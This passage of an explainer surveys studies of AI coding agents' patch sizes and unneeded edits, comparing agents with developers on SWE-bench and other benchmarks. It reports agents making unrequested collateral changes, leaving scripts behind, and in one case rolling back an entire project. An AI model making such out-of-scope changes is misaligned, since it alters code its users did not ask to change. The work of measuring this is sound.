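Suppose a program has two one-line bugs and a model edits ten lines. One of those lines is enough to fix the first bug, and the second bug needs two others. The tolerance allows up to three lines per bug, so all three lines count as necessary and the other seven are surplus. Precision is 3/10, or 0.3, and recall is 2/2, or 1. If the model had edited ten lines but fixed only the first bug, precision would be 0.1 and recall 0.5.

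Chai and colleagues explicitly told the models to make minimal edits. The table shows five of the nine models they tested on PDB-Single.

| Model | Programs that pass the tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
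| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Models can rank differently on pass rate and precision. GPT-5.1-Codex passes the tests more often than Qwen3-Coder (76% vs. 70%), but its precision is much lower (40% vs. 66%). A team that chose GPT-5.1-Codex for its pass rate would get more working programs, but would also have far more unnecessary edits to review.

Newer models show the same pattern on PDB-Wild. GPT-5.5 passes more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% vs. 75.8%) but has lower precision (60.9% vs. 77.8%). A higher pass rate doesn't have to mean lower precision, since Gemini 3.1 Pro passes 85.1% of the time and matches Opus 4.7's precision.

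Repeated attempts don't seem to improve precision. On 500 of the programs, Chai and colleagues allowed models up to three attempts and, in one setup, showed them the tests and error messages. More programs passed, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. Even Claude Code reached only about 50% precision.

### How fair are the precision scores?

Programmers with more than five years of Python experience rated how targeted the patches were on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated well with precision (0.72), though the two can still differ on individual patches.

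Chai and colleagues also read a sample of patches that passed the tests and fixed every planted bug, but had imperfect precision. In 66.8% of them, the model had changed code that was already correct. Another 13.7% had correct fixes that were longer than necessary, 9.8% added redundant checks, and 7.8% rewrote the program completely. In the remaining 1.9%, the model had fixed a bug that was in the original program. Such a repair lowers precision like any other extra edit, even though the program's owner would probably want it.

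Recall can also undercount correct repairs. When a model rewrites a large part of a program, the software may fail to match the new code to the planted bugs, so a correct repair gets no credit. This may explain why GPT-5.1-Codex's recall is lower than its pass rate. In other cases, a bug had several equally small fixes and the model chose one that differed from the reference.

Low precision may also be a sign of hidden faults. Chai and colleagues took 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with more thorough tests. LeetCode rejected four, which had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted patches. Four failures are far too few to establish a link, but one is plausible because a rewrite gives a model more chances to break something that the tests don't check.

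### An earlier measure based on test coverage

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured surplus edits before these benchmarks did. Its benchmark, CanItEdit, has 105 Python editing tasks with hand-written instructions and tests, covering bug fixes, new features and improvements. For edits that pass the tests, the ExcessCode score is the share of changed lines that the tests never execute. If a model changes 20 lines and the tests execute 18 of them, the score is 2/20, or 10%.

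ExcessCode can be computed without knowing the smallest fix, and a standard coverage tool can find the lines that didn't run. But it misses unneeded lines that do run. Every test of the shop's `is_valid` would execute the extra line `code = code.strip()`, so ExcessCode is 0 even though the tests pass without that line. The same problem affects many input checks, since the program evaluates the condition on every call even if the check never finds a problem.

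The published scores are very low. GPT-4 scored 0.15 with detailed instructions, and the scores must be percentages because some exceed 1. They may be low partly because the code that Cassano and colleagues print divides by the length of the whole comparison between the two versions, including unchanged lines. A small edit to a long file would therefore score lower than the definition implies.

GPT-4's score was 0.05 for bug fixes and 0.31 for edits that met new requirements. This difference is plausible because new requirements give the model more freedom to add things.

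### What if the tests are weak?

Every measure in this section relies on tests to decide which edits work, so weak tests distort them all. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) examined the tests in CanItEdit and a newer benchmark, EDIT-Bench, which takes its instructions from developers' everyday work. CanItEdit has a median of 13 tests per task, which typically execute the whole file. EDIT-Bench has a median of four, which typically execute 40% of the file.

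Among 39 EDIT-Bench tasks whose tests executed less than three quarters of the edited lines, 59% had tests that wouldn't detect changes outside the part the user asked to edit. One task is to add dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add them correctly, change the size of the network's other layers, and still pass.

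Weak tests also make the smallest accepted fix smaller. Deleting a safety check that no test covers doesn't make any test fail, so delta debugging would remove the check from a patch even if the user had asked for it. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur recommend that benchmarks test what an edit should preserve as well as what it should change. In another EDIT-Bench task, the user asked for a new method to save a table, and five of the 12 models they examined also removed the existing method for printing it. A test of the old method would catch the removal, whatever the size of the patch.

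### Most real tasks have no known smallest fix

Patches for planted bugs are unusually easy to judge because the correct fix restores the original code. Zhu and colleagues' known fixes change at most two lines of one function. The developer patches in SWE-bench are much larger on average, and there is often more than one reasonable way to divide the work between functions and files.

There is some evidence that models also over-edit when fixing real bugs, not just planted ones. Zhu and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Java bugs from Defects4J that the developers had fixed within a single method. Its successful fixes had an average excess of 0.105. But it fixed only 14.9% of the bugs, and those were probably among the easier ones.

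Chai and colleagues tested whether their bugs look realistic. They mixed 100 of their broken programs with 100 from DebugBench, an older collection, and asked experts which bugs had occurred naturally. The experts were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. But Chai and colleagues elsewhere describe DebugBench as synthetic too, so the test is little evidence that their bugs resemble natural ones. Even if the bugs were perfectly realistic, we would still need a way to measure tasks other than local repairs.

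Suppose the web shop's owner asks for gift cards. One agent writes a 600-line patch that lets customers spend part of a card and keep the rest. Another writes a 200-line patch that cancels the card after its first use. Both patches pass the tests. If the request didn't mention partial spending and no test covers it, the 200-line patch is closer to the minimum, even though the owner may consider the other 400 lines essential.

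## Are agents' patches larger than developers' patches?

The smallest fix for a real task is rarely known, so most studies compare each agent's patch with the developer's patch for the same task. Luo and colleagues did this for 28 systems on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, using only patches that passed the tests. The table shows how the median system differed from the developers, and how many systems averaged less than the developers on each measure.

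| Measure | Median system | Systems below the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Total changes | +122% | 0 of 28 |
| Net changes | +81% | 3 of 28 |
| Edited files | +13% | 5 of 28 |
| Added cyclomatic complexity | +44% | 6 of 28 |

Luo and colleagues write that all 28 systems exceed the developers on these four measures, but their results show this only for total changes. Three systems (Agentless, AutoCodeRover and Swe-Rizzo) are below the developers on the other three measures. The typical system changes more lines than the developers do, but not many more files. Another complexity measure, which estimates programming time from the operators and operands in the code, has a median difference of only 6%.

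### How much of the excess is leftover scripts?

A system from Zai that used the model GLM 4.6 had the largest average. Its patches had, on average, 15,143% more total changes than the developers', or about 152 times as many. Of its 341 successful patches, 320 contained test edits or leftover bug-reproduction scripts, which inflate the most extreme averages.

However, leftovers can't explain the whole difference. Five systems had none in any successful patch, and their total changes still exceeded the developers' by 18% to 98%. Fourteen systems had leftovers in at most six successful patches each, and their median excess was about 85%.

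### The same model in different harnesses

Several systems on the leaderboard share a model or a harness. The table shows some of Luo and colleagues' results. The last column is the share of successful patches that contained test edits or reproduction scripts.

| Harness | Model | Total changes | With test edits or scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +18% | 0% |
| AutoCodeRover | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +21% | 0% |
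| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1,009% | 81% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +276% | 3% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | +691% | 13% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | +466% | 28% |
| Lingxi | Claude 4 Sonnet | +82% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patches were close in size to the developers' with Agentless and about eleven times as large with SWE-agent. Each system resolved a different set of tasks, which could explain some of this gap. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by comparing 424 tasks for which every harness had produced a patch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average diff was 22 lines for Agentless, 23 for AutoCodeRover, 102 for SWE-agent and 474 for OpenHands, compared with 39 for the developers.

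The harnesses differ in how much they leave to the model. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of locating the faulty code, writing candidate patches and checking them. SWE-agent and OpenHands let the model choose which commands to run and which files to create, and any file it doesn't delete can end up in the patch. Agentless and AutoCodeRover added no files on average, while SWE-agent added 1.6 per patch and OpenHands added four. Difficulty can't explain the length of OpenHands' patches, because they were longest on average for the easiest tasks. They averaged 857 lines for tasks a person could do in under 15 minutes, compared with 260 for tasks that would take one to four hours.

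These two studies seem to disagree about Agentless. Luo and colleagues found that its patches are 18% larger than the developers', but Ceka and colleagues found that they were little more than half as long. One reason is that the studies average differently. Suppose a developer changes 4 lines for one task and 100 for another, and an agent changes 8 and 50. The ratios of the agent's patch size to the developer's are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the agent's patches are 25% larger on average. But the agent changed 58 lines in total and the developer 104, so measured by total lines, the agent's patches are 44% smaller.

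The other reason is that Luo and colleagues included only successful patches, while Ceka and colleagues' diff lengths include failures. On easy tasks, Agentless and the developers both averaged about 19 lines. On tasks of one to four hours, the developers averaged 116 lines and Agentless 33, but agents rarely solved those tasks. Successful patches therefore come mostly from tasks with short developer patches, where a few extra lines produce a large ratio.

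### Do better systems write larger patches?

Luo and colleagues also found that systems that repeatedly revised a candidate patch averaged 406% more total changes than the developers, compared with 96% more for systems that did not. The 12 higher-ranked systems averaged 223% more and the 12 lower-ranked ones 118% more, but these two averages match the individual results only without the four systems that averaged over 1,000% more. Without those four, the medians are 126% and 67% more, so the gap between higher- and lower-ranked systems doesn't depend on a few large values.

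The amount of code shown to the model had a less clear effect. Systems that selected context by its structure, such as whole functions or classes, averaged +73%. Those that chose context as they went averaged +106%, those with access to the full repository averaged +221%, and those that showed the model a fixed window of code averaged +300%. However, the difference between the fixed-window systems and those that chose context as they went was not statistically significant. Cliff's delta was only 0.03, which means that if one patch were drawn from each group, either would be almost equally likely to be the larger. A minority of huge patches must be responsible for most of the gap between the two averages.

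Even for repeated revision, the delta was a modest 0.21, which means that the system with revision produced the larger patch in about 60% of pairs if ties are rare.

Revision could plausibly enlarge patches, because the model has a reason to add code after each failed test but no reason to remove any after a passing one. However, Luo and colleagues compared finished systems rather than turning revision on and off within one system. Systems with revision may also use different models, give them more tools or leave more files behind. Higher-ranked systems also solve different tasks, which changes the developer patches in the comparison. Luo and colleagues therefore describe the results as associations rather than causes.

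The association also has exceptions. Trae resolved the most tasks of the 28 systems, 376 of 500, with an excess of 98%, and Lingxi resolved 373 with an excess of 82%. Both excesses are below the median, so a system can rank near the top without especially large patches.

### Refactorings mixed into fixes

Tian and colleagues found that agents did less unrequested refactoring than developers, although longer patches might be expected to contain more. They examined 3,691 patches for 128 Java issues, written by agents built on three harnesses and 12 models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the issues was mainly a request for refactoring, so they called any refactoring in these patches "tangled". They found the refactorings with RefactoringMiner, the tool that had suggested labels to Herbold and colleagues' volunteers.

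| Source | Patches with a refactoring | Refactorings per patch | Types found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 36.7% | 1.75 | 46 |
| All agents | 21.4% | 0.66 | 73 |
| SWE-agent | 25.9% | 1.19 | 73 |
| Agentless | 22.0% | 0.38 | 35 |
| OpenHands | 14.7% | 0.26 | 36 |

None of the 12 models refactored as often as the developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate among the models, at 28.8%. Only the developer's patch contained a refactoring in about a quarter of the comparisons, and only the agent's did in about a tenth.

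Tian and colleagues also conclude that agents' refactorings are more diverse, because they found 73 types in agents' patches and 46 in developers'. This comparison is unfair to the agents, since their patches contained 2,429 refactorings and the developers' only 224, and a larger collection will usually contain more rare types. Agentless and OpenHands each had more refactorings than the developers but fewer types.

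The agents' most common refactoring was giving part of an expression its own variable name, while developers most often moved code into a new method. Some refactorings may have been necessary for the fix, because the tool also counts adding a parameter to a method, which a new feature can require. The rates therefore don't show how often either group made unwanted changes.

Averages can also hide serious cases. Tian and colleagues excluded two patches, of 476 and 111 files, in which OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Pro had rolled back the whole jackson-databind project to older versions. RefactoringMiner had incorrectly detected 1,122 refactorings in these rollbacks. Excluding them makes sense in a study of refactoring, but they are extreme examples of collateral change, and could have been flagged by their file counts alone.

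Patches with a refactoring were less likely to compile, with an odds ratio of 0.42 after accounting for the task, model, harness and patch size. For example, if 50 of 100 patches without a refactoring compiled, about 30 of 100 otherwise similar patches with one would compile. Refactoring was not significantly associated with resolving the issue. It may not be what causes the compilation failures, since a model that misunderstands the code may both restructure it badly and make other mistakes.

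In at least one case, though, the refactoring clearly caused the failure. The task was to let a jackson-databind class update an existing object. Successful patches added a second version of the `deserialize` method with an extra parameter. Agentless, using Qwen2.5-72B, instead added the parameter to the existing method. Java required the class to keep the original version, so the program no longer compiled.

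### The same model on different benchmarks

The same model in the same harness can write larger patches than developers on one benchmark and smaller patches on another. Shayanfar and colleagues ran three Claude models in Claude Code and three Qwen models in Qwen Code on 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 1,083 of the tasks. Its successful patches were larger than the developers' on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench, whether measured in files, lines or modified functions. On the other three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, its median patch was about the same size as the developer's.

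FeatBench and FeatureBench are both meant to test how agents add new features, but their tasks are built differently. FeatBench uses pull requests in which the developer changed existing functions without adding or deleting any. A language model rewrites each pull request as a description with no hints about the implementation. Suppose the web shop wants to let customers combine two discount codes, and its developer does this by editing one function. An agent that adds a helper function has a reasonable design, but its patch will probably be larger than the developer's. The benchmark excludes the opposite case, where the developer added a helper and the agent didn't.

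FeatureBench asks agents to restore deleted code, with at least 100 lines removed in each task. Most tasks keep the names and parameters of the missing functions, so the agent has less to design. Agents can also shorten their patches by skipping comments and docstrings, but this doesn't fully explain why Opus modified fewer files and functions. Opus may have found shorter solutions, or it may have left out parts of the feature that the tests didn't check.

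Hints could be one reason for the difference. A third feature benchmark, FEA-Bench, supplies function signatures and descriptions, and Opus's patches there were close to the developers' in size. But Shayanfar and colleagues didn't test the same tasks with and without hints, and the benchmarks also use different projects and selection rules.

The result for SWE-bench Verified is much lower than the +122% from Luo and colleagues. Opus 4.6 is newer than the models in their survey, and Shayanfar and colleagues report a median over tasks, which a few very large patches cannot raise. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

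Agents' pull requests on GitHub aren't consistently larger than human ones either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests modified fewer files on average in every quarter studied, but the differences were negligible. As in Pham and Ghaleb's data, the agents and humans worked on different tasks.

### Does a successful patch match the developer's in size?

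In Shayanfar and colleagues' study, successful runs by larger Claude models more often edited about as many files as the developer did (0.8 to 1.25 times as many). Haiku 4.5 did so in 17% of its successful runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 41% and Opus 4.6 in 54%. Qwen showed no such trend. At all three model sizes, about 20% of its successful patches were close to the developer's count, and roughly 60% to 70% edited more than twice as many files.

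A rule that rejected every patch with more than twice the developer's file count would therefore reject most of Qwen's successful patches but affect Opus much less. Unsuccessful patches were generally more likely than successful ones to be smaller than the developer's, perhaps because the agent had left out part of the change.

File counts were more strongly associated with success than line counts for all six models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 for files and from 0.10 to 0.33 for lines. Neither is strong enough to predict whether a particular patch will pass.

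These figures also don't give the success rate for patches of a given size. For example, 54% of Opus's successful patches changed the same number of files as the developer's patch, but that isn't the success rate of all patches that did so. The figures also don't prove that a larger model makes a more compact patch for the same task, because each model solved a different set of tasks. The Claude and Qwen models ran in different harnesses, which may partly explain the contrast between the two families.

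### Counting tests, documentation and code

The most recent comparison covers 18 models in a single harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI. Goel and colleagues compared the models' successful patches on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' patches in three ways. A ratio above 1 means the agent changed more lines than the developer.

| Lines counted | Median model | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| All lines | 2.33 | 0.94 to 5.10 |
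| Lines outside test files | 1.09 | 0.79 to 2.03 |
| Code only | 0.86 | 0.72 to 1.36 |

The first row isn't a like-for-like comparison, because SWE-bench removes the developer's tests from the reference patch but leaves the agent's tests in its patch. If a developer and an agent each fix a bug in five lines and add a 20-line test, the agent appears to have changed five times as many lines. The last row also leaves out documentation, settings, comments and formatting. By that count, 14 of the 18 models changed less code than the developers did. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5 and three versions of Gemini Flash.

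The code-only figures divide the agent's total across all tasks by the developer's total, so tasks with large developer patches have the most influence. When Goel and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for each task, the median was 1.00. There is good evidence that most agents add more lines to a repository than the SWE-bench reference patch does, but not that current models generally write more code than developers to solve the same problem. The same model can still appear to write excess code if the harness leaves files behind or the benchmark's developer patches are unusually compact.

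## Is the extra code in agents' patches unneeded?

A patch's length doesn't show whether the task requires all of its code, but researchers often treat a patch as bloated if it is longer than the developer's. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, for example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the developer patches "ideal", note that agents' patches are consistently longer, and give this as one reason people find agents' work hard to verify. To test whether the extra code was needed, Goel and colleagues removed pieces of agents' patches and checked whether the tests still passed.

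The study used 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 932 solved tasks from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. DeepSWE asks for new features, and its patches have about six times as many separate blocks of changes as those for SWE-bench Verified.

### How to score a patch by removing its parts

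The method has five steps:

1. Replay the run. An agent's log lists its edits but not what the files looked like in between, so the software repeats the edits in order and notes which step last wrote or deleted each line. Goel and colleagues dropped the 3.3% of SWE-bench runs whose replay didn't exactly match the submitted patch.
2. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a stretch of changed lines in one file, and two stretches with at most one unchanged line between them form a single block. A new or deleted file is also one block. The software sorts the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
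3. Trace each block to the latest step that changed any of its lines, and label the purpose of that step, such as reproducing the bug or writing the fix. Simple rules label some steps and a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labels the rest.
4. Revert one block, leave the rest of the patch in place, and rerun the task's tests.
5. Mark the block as needed if the tests fail and as unneeded if they pass. Restore it and move on to the next.

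The necessity precision of a patch is the share of its blocks that are needed:

$$NP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of blocks, and $r_i$ is 1 if the tests fail without block $i$ and 0 if they pass.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bug in which the function `parse_date` raises an error instead of returning `None` when it receives empty text. The agent's patch has four blocks.

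| Block | Purpose of the step that wrote it | Tests without it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the type of the input | Trying out a hypothesis | Pass |
| Log a debugging message | Trying out a hypothesis | Pass |
| Return `None` for an empty text | Writing the fix | Fail |
| Rename a local variable | Refining the fix | Pass |

Only one block is needed, so the necessity precision is 1/4. A score of 1 would mean that the patch is 1-minimal, which is the goal of delta debugging.

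The main results cover only code blocks. SWE-bench restores the project's test files before it grades a patch, so reverting an agent's own tests almost never affects the result, and nearly all of them would look unneeded if they were included.

A patch with only one code block always gets a perfect score of 1, because reverting the block brings the bug back. Such patches make up half of the developers' patches, 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 39% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The web shop's disastrous fix, `return bool(code)`, would also score 1.

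### Longer patches with mostly needed code

In the size comparison, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer but slightly less code. The average code necessity on SWE-bench Verified was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models scored significantly higher than developers on the same tasks, four did not differ significantly, and three versions of Gemini Flash scored significantly lower.

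On DeepSWE, agents averaged 0.797 and developers 0.785. This small advantage disappears on the tasks that both solved, and no model scored significantly higher than the developers. By this measure, most agents' code is no more bloated than developers' code.

About 26% of the code blocks in agents' SWE-bench patches were unneeded (3,987 of roughly 15,200), compared with 33% in developers' patches (434 of 1,317). The agents' average score of 0.887 suggests a share of only about 11% because many patches automatically score 1. In patches with at least two code blocks, agents averaged about 0.75 and developers 0.73, so a reviewer can expect much more than 11% of the blocks in such a patch to be unneeded.

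### What the unneeded blocks do

A block the tests don't need might be unnecessary, or it might do something the tests don't check. Goel and colleagues examined 3,559 such blocks from agents' patches with behavioural probes, which are short scripts that call the changed code with different inputs and print the results. They modelled the probes on PatchDiff, a tool Wang and colleagues built to find tests on which an agent's patch and the developer's patch behave differently.

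GPT-6.1 Sol wrote eight probes for each block. It was given the issue and the lines that reverting the block would change, but not the task's tests or the developer's patch. The researchers then ran each probe on three versions of the program: one with the agent's full patch, one with that patch minus the block, and one with the developer's patch.

Suppose a probe gives the web shop a valid code followed by a space. The shop accepts the code only if the agent's patch includes the line `code = code.strip()`, so the line changes the program's behaviour. If the developer's version also rejects the code, it behaves like the agent's patch without that line for this input.

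| Result of the probes | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's patch behaves like the agent's patch without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Developer's patch behaves like the agent's full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Developer's patch behaves like neither | 169 | 4.7% |
| Mixed results | 133 | 3.7% |
| Removing the block makes no difference | 408 | 11.5% |

Removing a block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. For example, the program might raise an error for an input it had accepted before. Reviewers therefore can't assume that unneeded code is harmless. Only the last row contains code with no visible effect, such as a duplicate check.

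The blocks in the top row, about a tenth of all the agents' code blocks, are the most likely to be collateral changes because they change something that the developer left alone. A difference from the developer's patch is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The owner may want some of these changes, such as the line that removes stray spaces. Wang and colleagues found that 29.6% of the agent patches they tested behaved differently from the developer's patch, although SWE-bench had accepted all of them. They inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged only 28.6% to be certainly incorrect.

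The 89% figure also depends on which model writes the probes. When Claude Opus 5.5 also judged 388 of the blocks, it found a change in 81% of them, compared with 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol. As a check, the researchers probed 112 blocks that the tests do need and detected a change every time.

### Why a stronger oracle reverses the comparison

It would be surprising if a third of the developers' code blocks served no purpose. Some are probably unrelated changes that the developers mixed into their fixes, but the tests also miss useful code. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in Django, a Python web framework, in which the program has to pass a database password to another program as text. The developer's patch converts the password to text first. The tests use only passwords that are already text, so 25 agent patches passed without the conversion. If an agent had put the conversion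 in a separate block, these tests would have marked it as unneeded.

Goel and colleagues therefore built a stronger oracle from the tests and the probes. It also counts a block as needed if the block changes the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. The 1,263 agent blocks in the second row of the table above count as needed under this added criterion. A more lenient oracle they tried counts a block as needed if it changes the program's behaviour in any way.

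| A block is needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour as the developer's patch does | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Agents are 2.3 percentage points ahead of developers with the tests alone, but with the stronger oracle they are 4.5 points behind, and 11 points behind in patches with at least two code blocks. Twelve of the 18 models then score significantly lower than developers, and none scores higher.

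But the stronger oracle favours developers by design. A developer's block that changes behaviour always matches the developer's patch, because it is part of that patch. The oracle therefore accepts all such blocks, which are 84% of the developers' unneeded blocks, but only 35.5% of the agents'. For example, the line that removes stray spaces counts as needed if the shop's developer adds it, but as unneeded if only the agent does. Even an unrelated improvement counts as needed if the developer made it.

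The lenient oracle treats both sides equally and puts agents slightly ahead, by 0.8 points. But it is a poor measure of over-editing because it counts any change with a visible effect as needed, including the changes that reviewers worry about most. For example, if an agent changed the format of the shop's receipts while fixing the discount bug, that change would count as needed.

These results don't show that agents generally write cleaner or messier patches than developers. The answer depends on whether useful behaviour that the tests don't check counts as needed, and on who decides what is useful. The probes cover only SWE-bench Verified, so the comparison on DeepSWE relies on the tests alone.

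Adding more tests doesn't automatically solve this problem. Yu and colleagues had language models write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, partly by inventing plausible but wrong patches and finding tests that would catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about 20%. But some of the tests also enforced details of the developer's solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

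### Does the score find misplaced code better than size does?

If necessity is a better guide to over-editing than size, it should better identify edits that a developer wouldn't have made. Goel and colleagues tested this using the location of each block. They called a block "outside-patch" if it was outside every function the developer's patch touched. Of the agents' 14,591 code blocks, 2,607 (about 18%) were outside-patch.

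They compared two predictors of whether a block was outside: whether the tests had marked it as unneeded, and how large it was. They scored each predictor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen outside block has a higher score than a randomly chosen inside block, with a tie counting as half. A perfect predictor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

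The unneeded flag had an AUROC of 0.718. The counts below are approximate, because they follow from rounded figures.

| Location of the block | Flagged as unneeded | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the developer's functions | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Inside the developer's functions | 2,150 | 9,830 |

The tests flagged about 62% of outside blocks and 18% of inside blocks. In a random pair of one outside and one inside block, they would flag only the outside block 51% of the time (0.62 × 0.82). They would flag both blocks or neither in another 42% of pairs. Half of these ties count as correct, which gives 0.51 + 0.21 = 0.72.

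Large blocks were no more likely than small ones to be in the wrong place. Block size predicted misplacement with an AUROC of 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. This is strong evidence against using the size of an individual edit to find misplaced code.

Size was more informative for whole patches. The share of a patch's lines that were unneeded had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the share outside the developer's functions, 0.25 with the number of lines relative to the developer's patch, and 0.21 with edit distance. A patch much longer than the developer's is therefore somewhat more likely to contain misplaced code, but its length doesn't show where that code is.

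The flag is still too imprecise for automatic deletion. Its recall is 0.62, so a reviewer who read only the flagged blocks, about a quarter of the total, would find 62% of the blocks outside the functions that the developer changed. Its precision is 0.43, so more than half of the flagged blocks are inside those functions. Goel and colleagues say these blocks add unrequested behaviour or useless checks. If so, many of them are over-edits too, and the precision figure understates how useful the flag is.

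However, location is an imperfect test of whether an edit is excessive. If an agent correctly fixes a bug in a different function from the one the developer changed, its fix is an outside block even though it is necessary. The tests and the developer's patch also come from the same pull request, so the tests mostly run code near the developer's changes. Reverting code elsewhere is therefore less likely to make a test fail, even if that code is useful. This could account for part of the flag's advantage over size.

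Human judgments would be more convincing. Goel and colleagues planned to ask people which blocks they would remove and prepared a sample of 80, but no person has labelled them yet. Two language models, both among the 18 in the study, have labelled the sample, and their labels matched on 72 blocks.

### Unneeded code comes from the fix

An agent tries things out while looking for a bug, and some of those experiments could end up in the final patch. Goel and colleagues predicted before the study that debugging would account for at least 40% of unneeded changes. In code, debugging accounted for only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, or 3.9%. The table shows the results for SWE-bench Verified.

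| Purpose of the step | Share of all unneeded code blocks | Unneeded share of the blocks it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 83% | 25% |
| Refining the fix | 11% | 29% |
| Trying out a hypothesis | 3% | 40% |
| Undoing earlier changes | 2% | 53% |
| Reproducing the bug | 1% | 30% |

Code from experiments is more likely to be unneeded than code from the fix, but very little experimental code remains in the final patch. Unneeded code in the patch is therefore more often like the renamed variable in the `parse_date` example than like the debugging message. The pattern is the same in DeepSWE, where 72% of unneeded code came from writing the fix and 22% from refining it.

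This differs from the SWE-bench leaderboard of November 2025, where leftover scripts inflated the largest patches. Copilot CLI and the newer models seem to leave far fewer scripts behind. Luo and colleagues also found that systems that repeatedly revised their work produced much larger patches. In Copilot CLI, revised code was only slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from the first version of the fix, so revision doesn't seem to be a major source of unneeded code there.

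The debugging share may be a little too low, because each block counts towards the last step that changed it. If an agent adds a check as an experiment and later edits it while writing the fix, the check counts as part of the fix. The labels also come from a language model, and no person checked them. A second model agreed with 84.4% of the labels in a sample of 10,000 steps. Most often, when the two disagreed, the second model labelled a debugging step as fixing, which would lower the debugging share.

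### Which models leave the most unneeded code?

The table shows nine of the 18 models, ordered by code necessity on SWE-bench Verified. The fourth column gives the number of code lines the agent changed divided by the number the developer changed.

| Model | SWE-bench resolve rate | SWE-bench necessity | Code lines relative to developer | DeepSWE resolve rate | DeepSWE necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
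| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 0.74 | 21.2% | 0.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.4% | 0.929 | 0.72 | 56.6% | 0.821 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 0.86 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 0.91 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.4% | 0.897 | 0.86 | 66.4% | 0.822 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.4% | 0.887 | 0.84 | 68.1% | 0.767 |
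| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 1.36 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | 1.32 | 65.5% | 0.748 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solve almost the same share of SWE-bench tasks, but Sonnet leaves an average of 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini leaves 1.23. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between resolve rate and necessity was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

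On DeepSWE, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Harder tasks don't seem to be the main reason, because the correlation was still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved. Perhaps models that build more into a feature are more likely to pass tests for things the request left vague. But the trend is based on only 17 models and has exceptions. Kimi K3 solved about two thirds of the tasks and still left less unneeded code than the average model did on the same tasks.

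Size predicts differences in necessity between models better than it predicts whether an individual block is needed. The four models that changed the most code relative to developers (the three Gemini Flash models and Claude Haiku 4.5) had the four lowest necessity scores, and the three that changed the least had the three highest. This pattern appears only when tests and documentation are excluded, and size doesn't separate models with similar totals. For example, Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol change almost the same amount of code, but Sonnet's necessity score is higher.

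The three Gemini Flash models still scored significantly below developers on the 99 fully graded tasks that every model solved, so these differences aren't just a result of each model having solved different tasks. The ranking of models barely changed when Goel and colleagues gave longer blocks more weight or excluded patches with a single code block.

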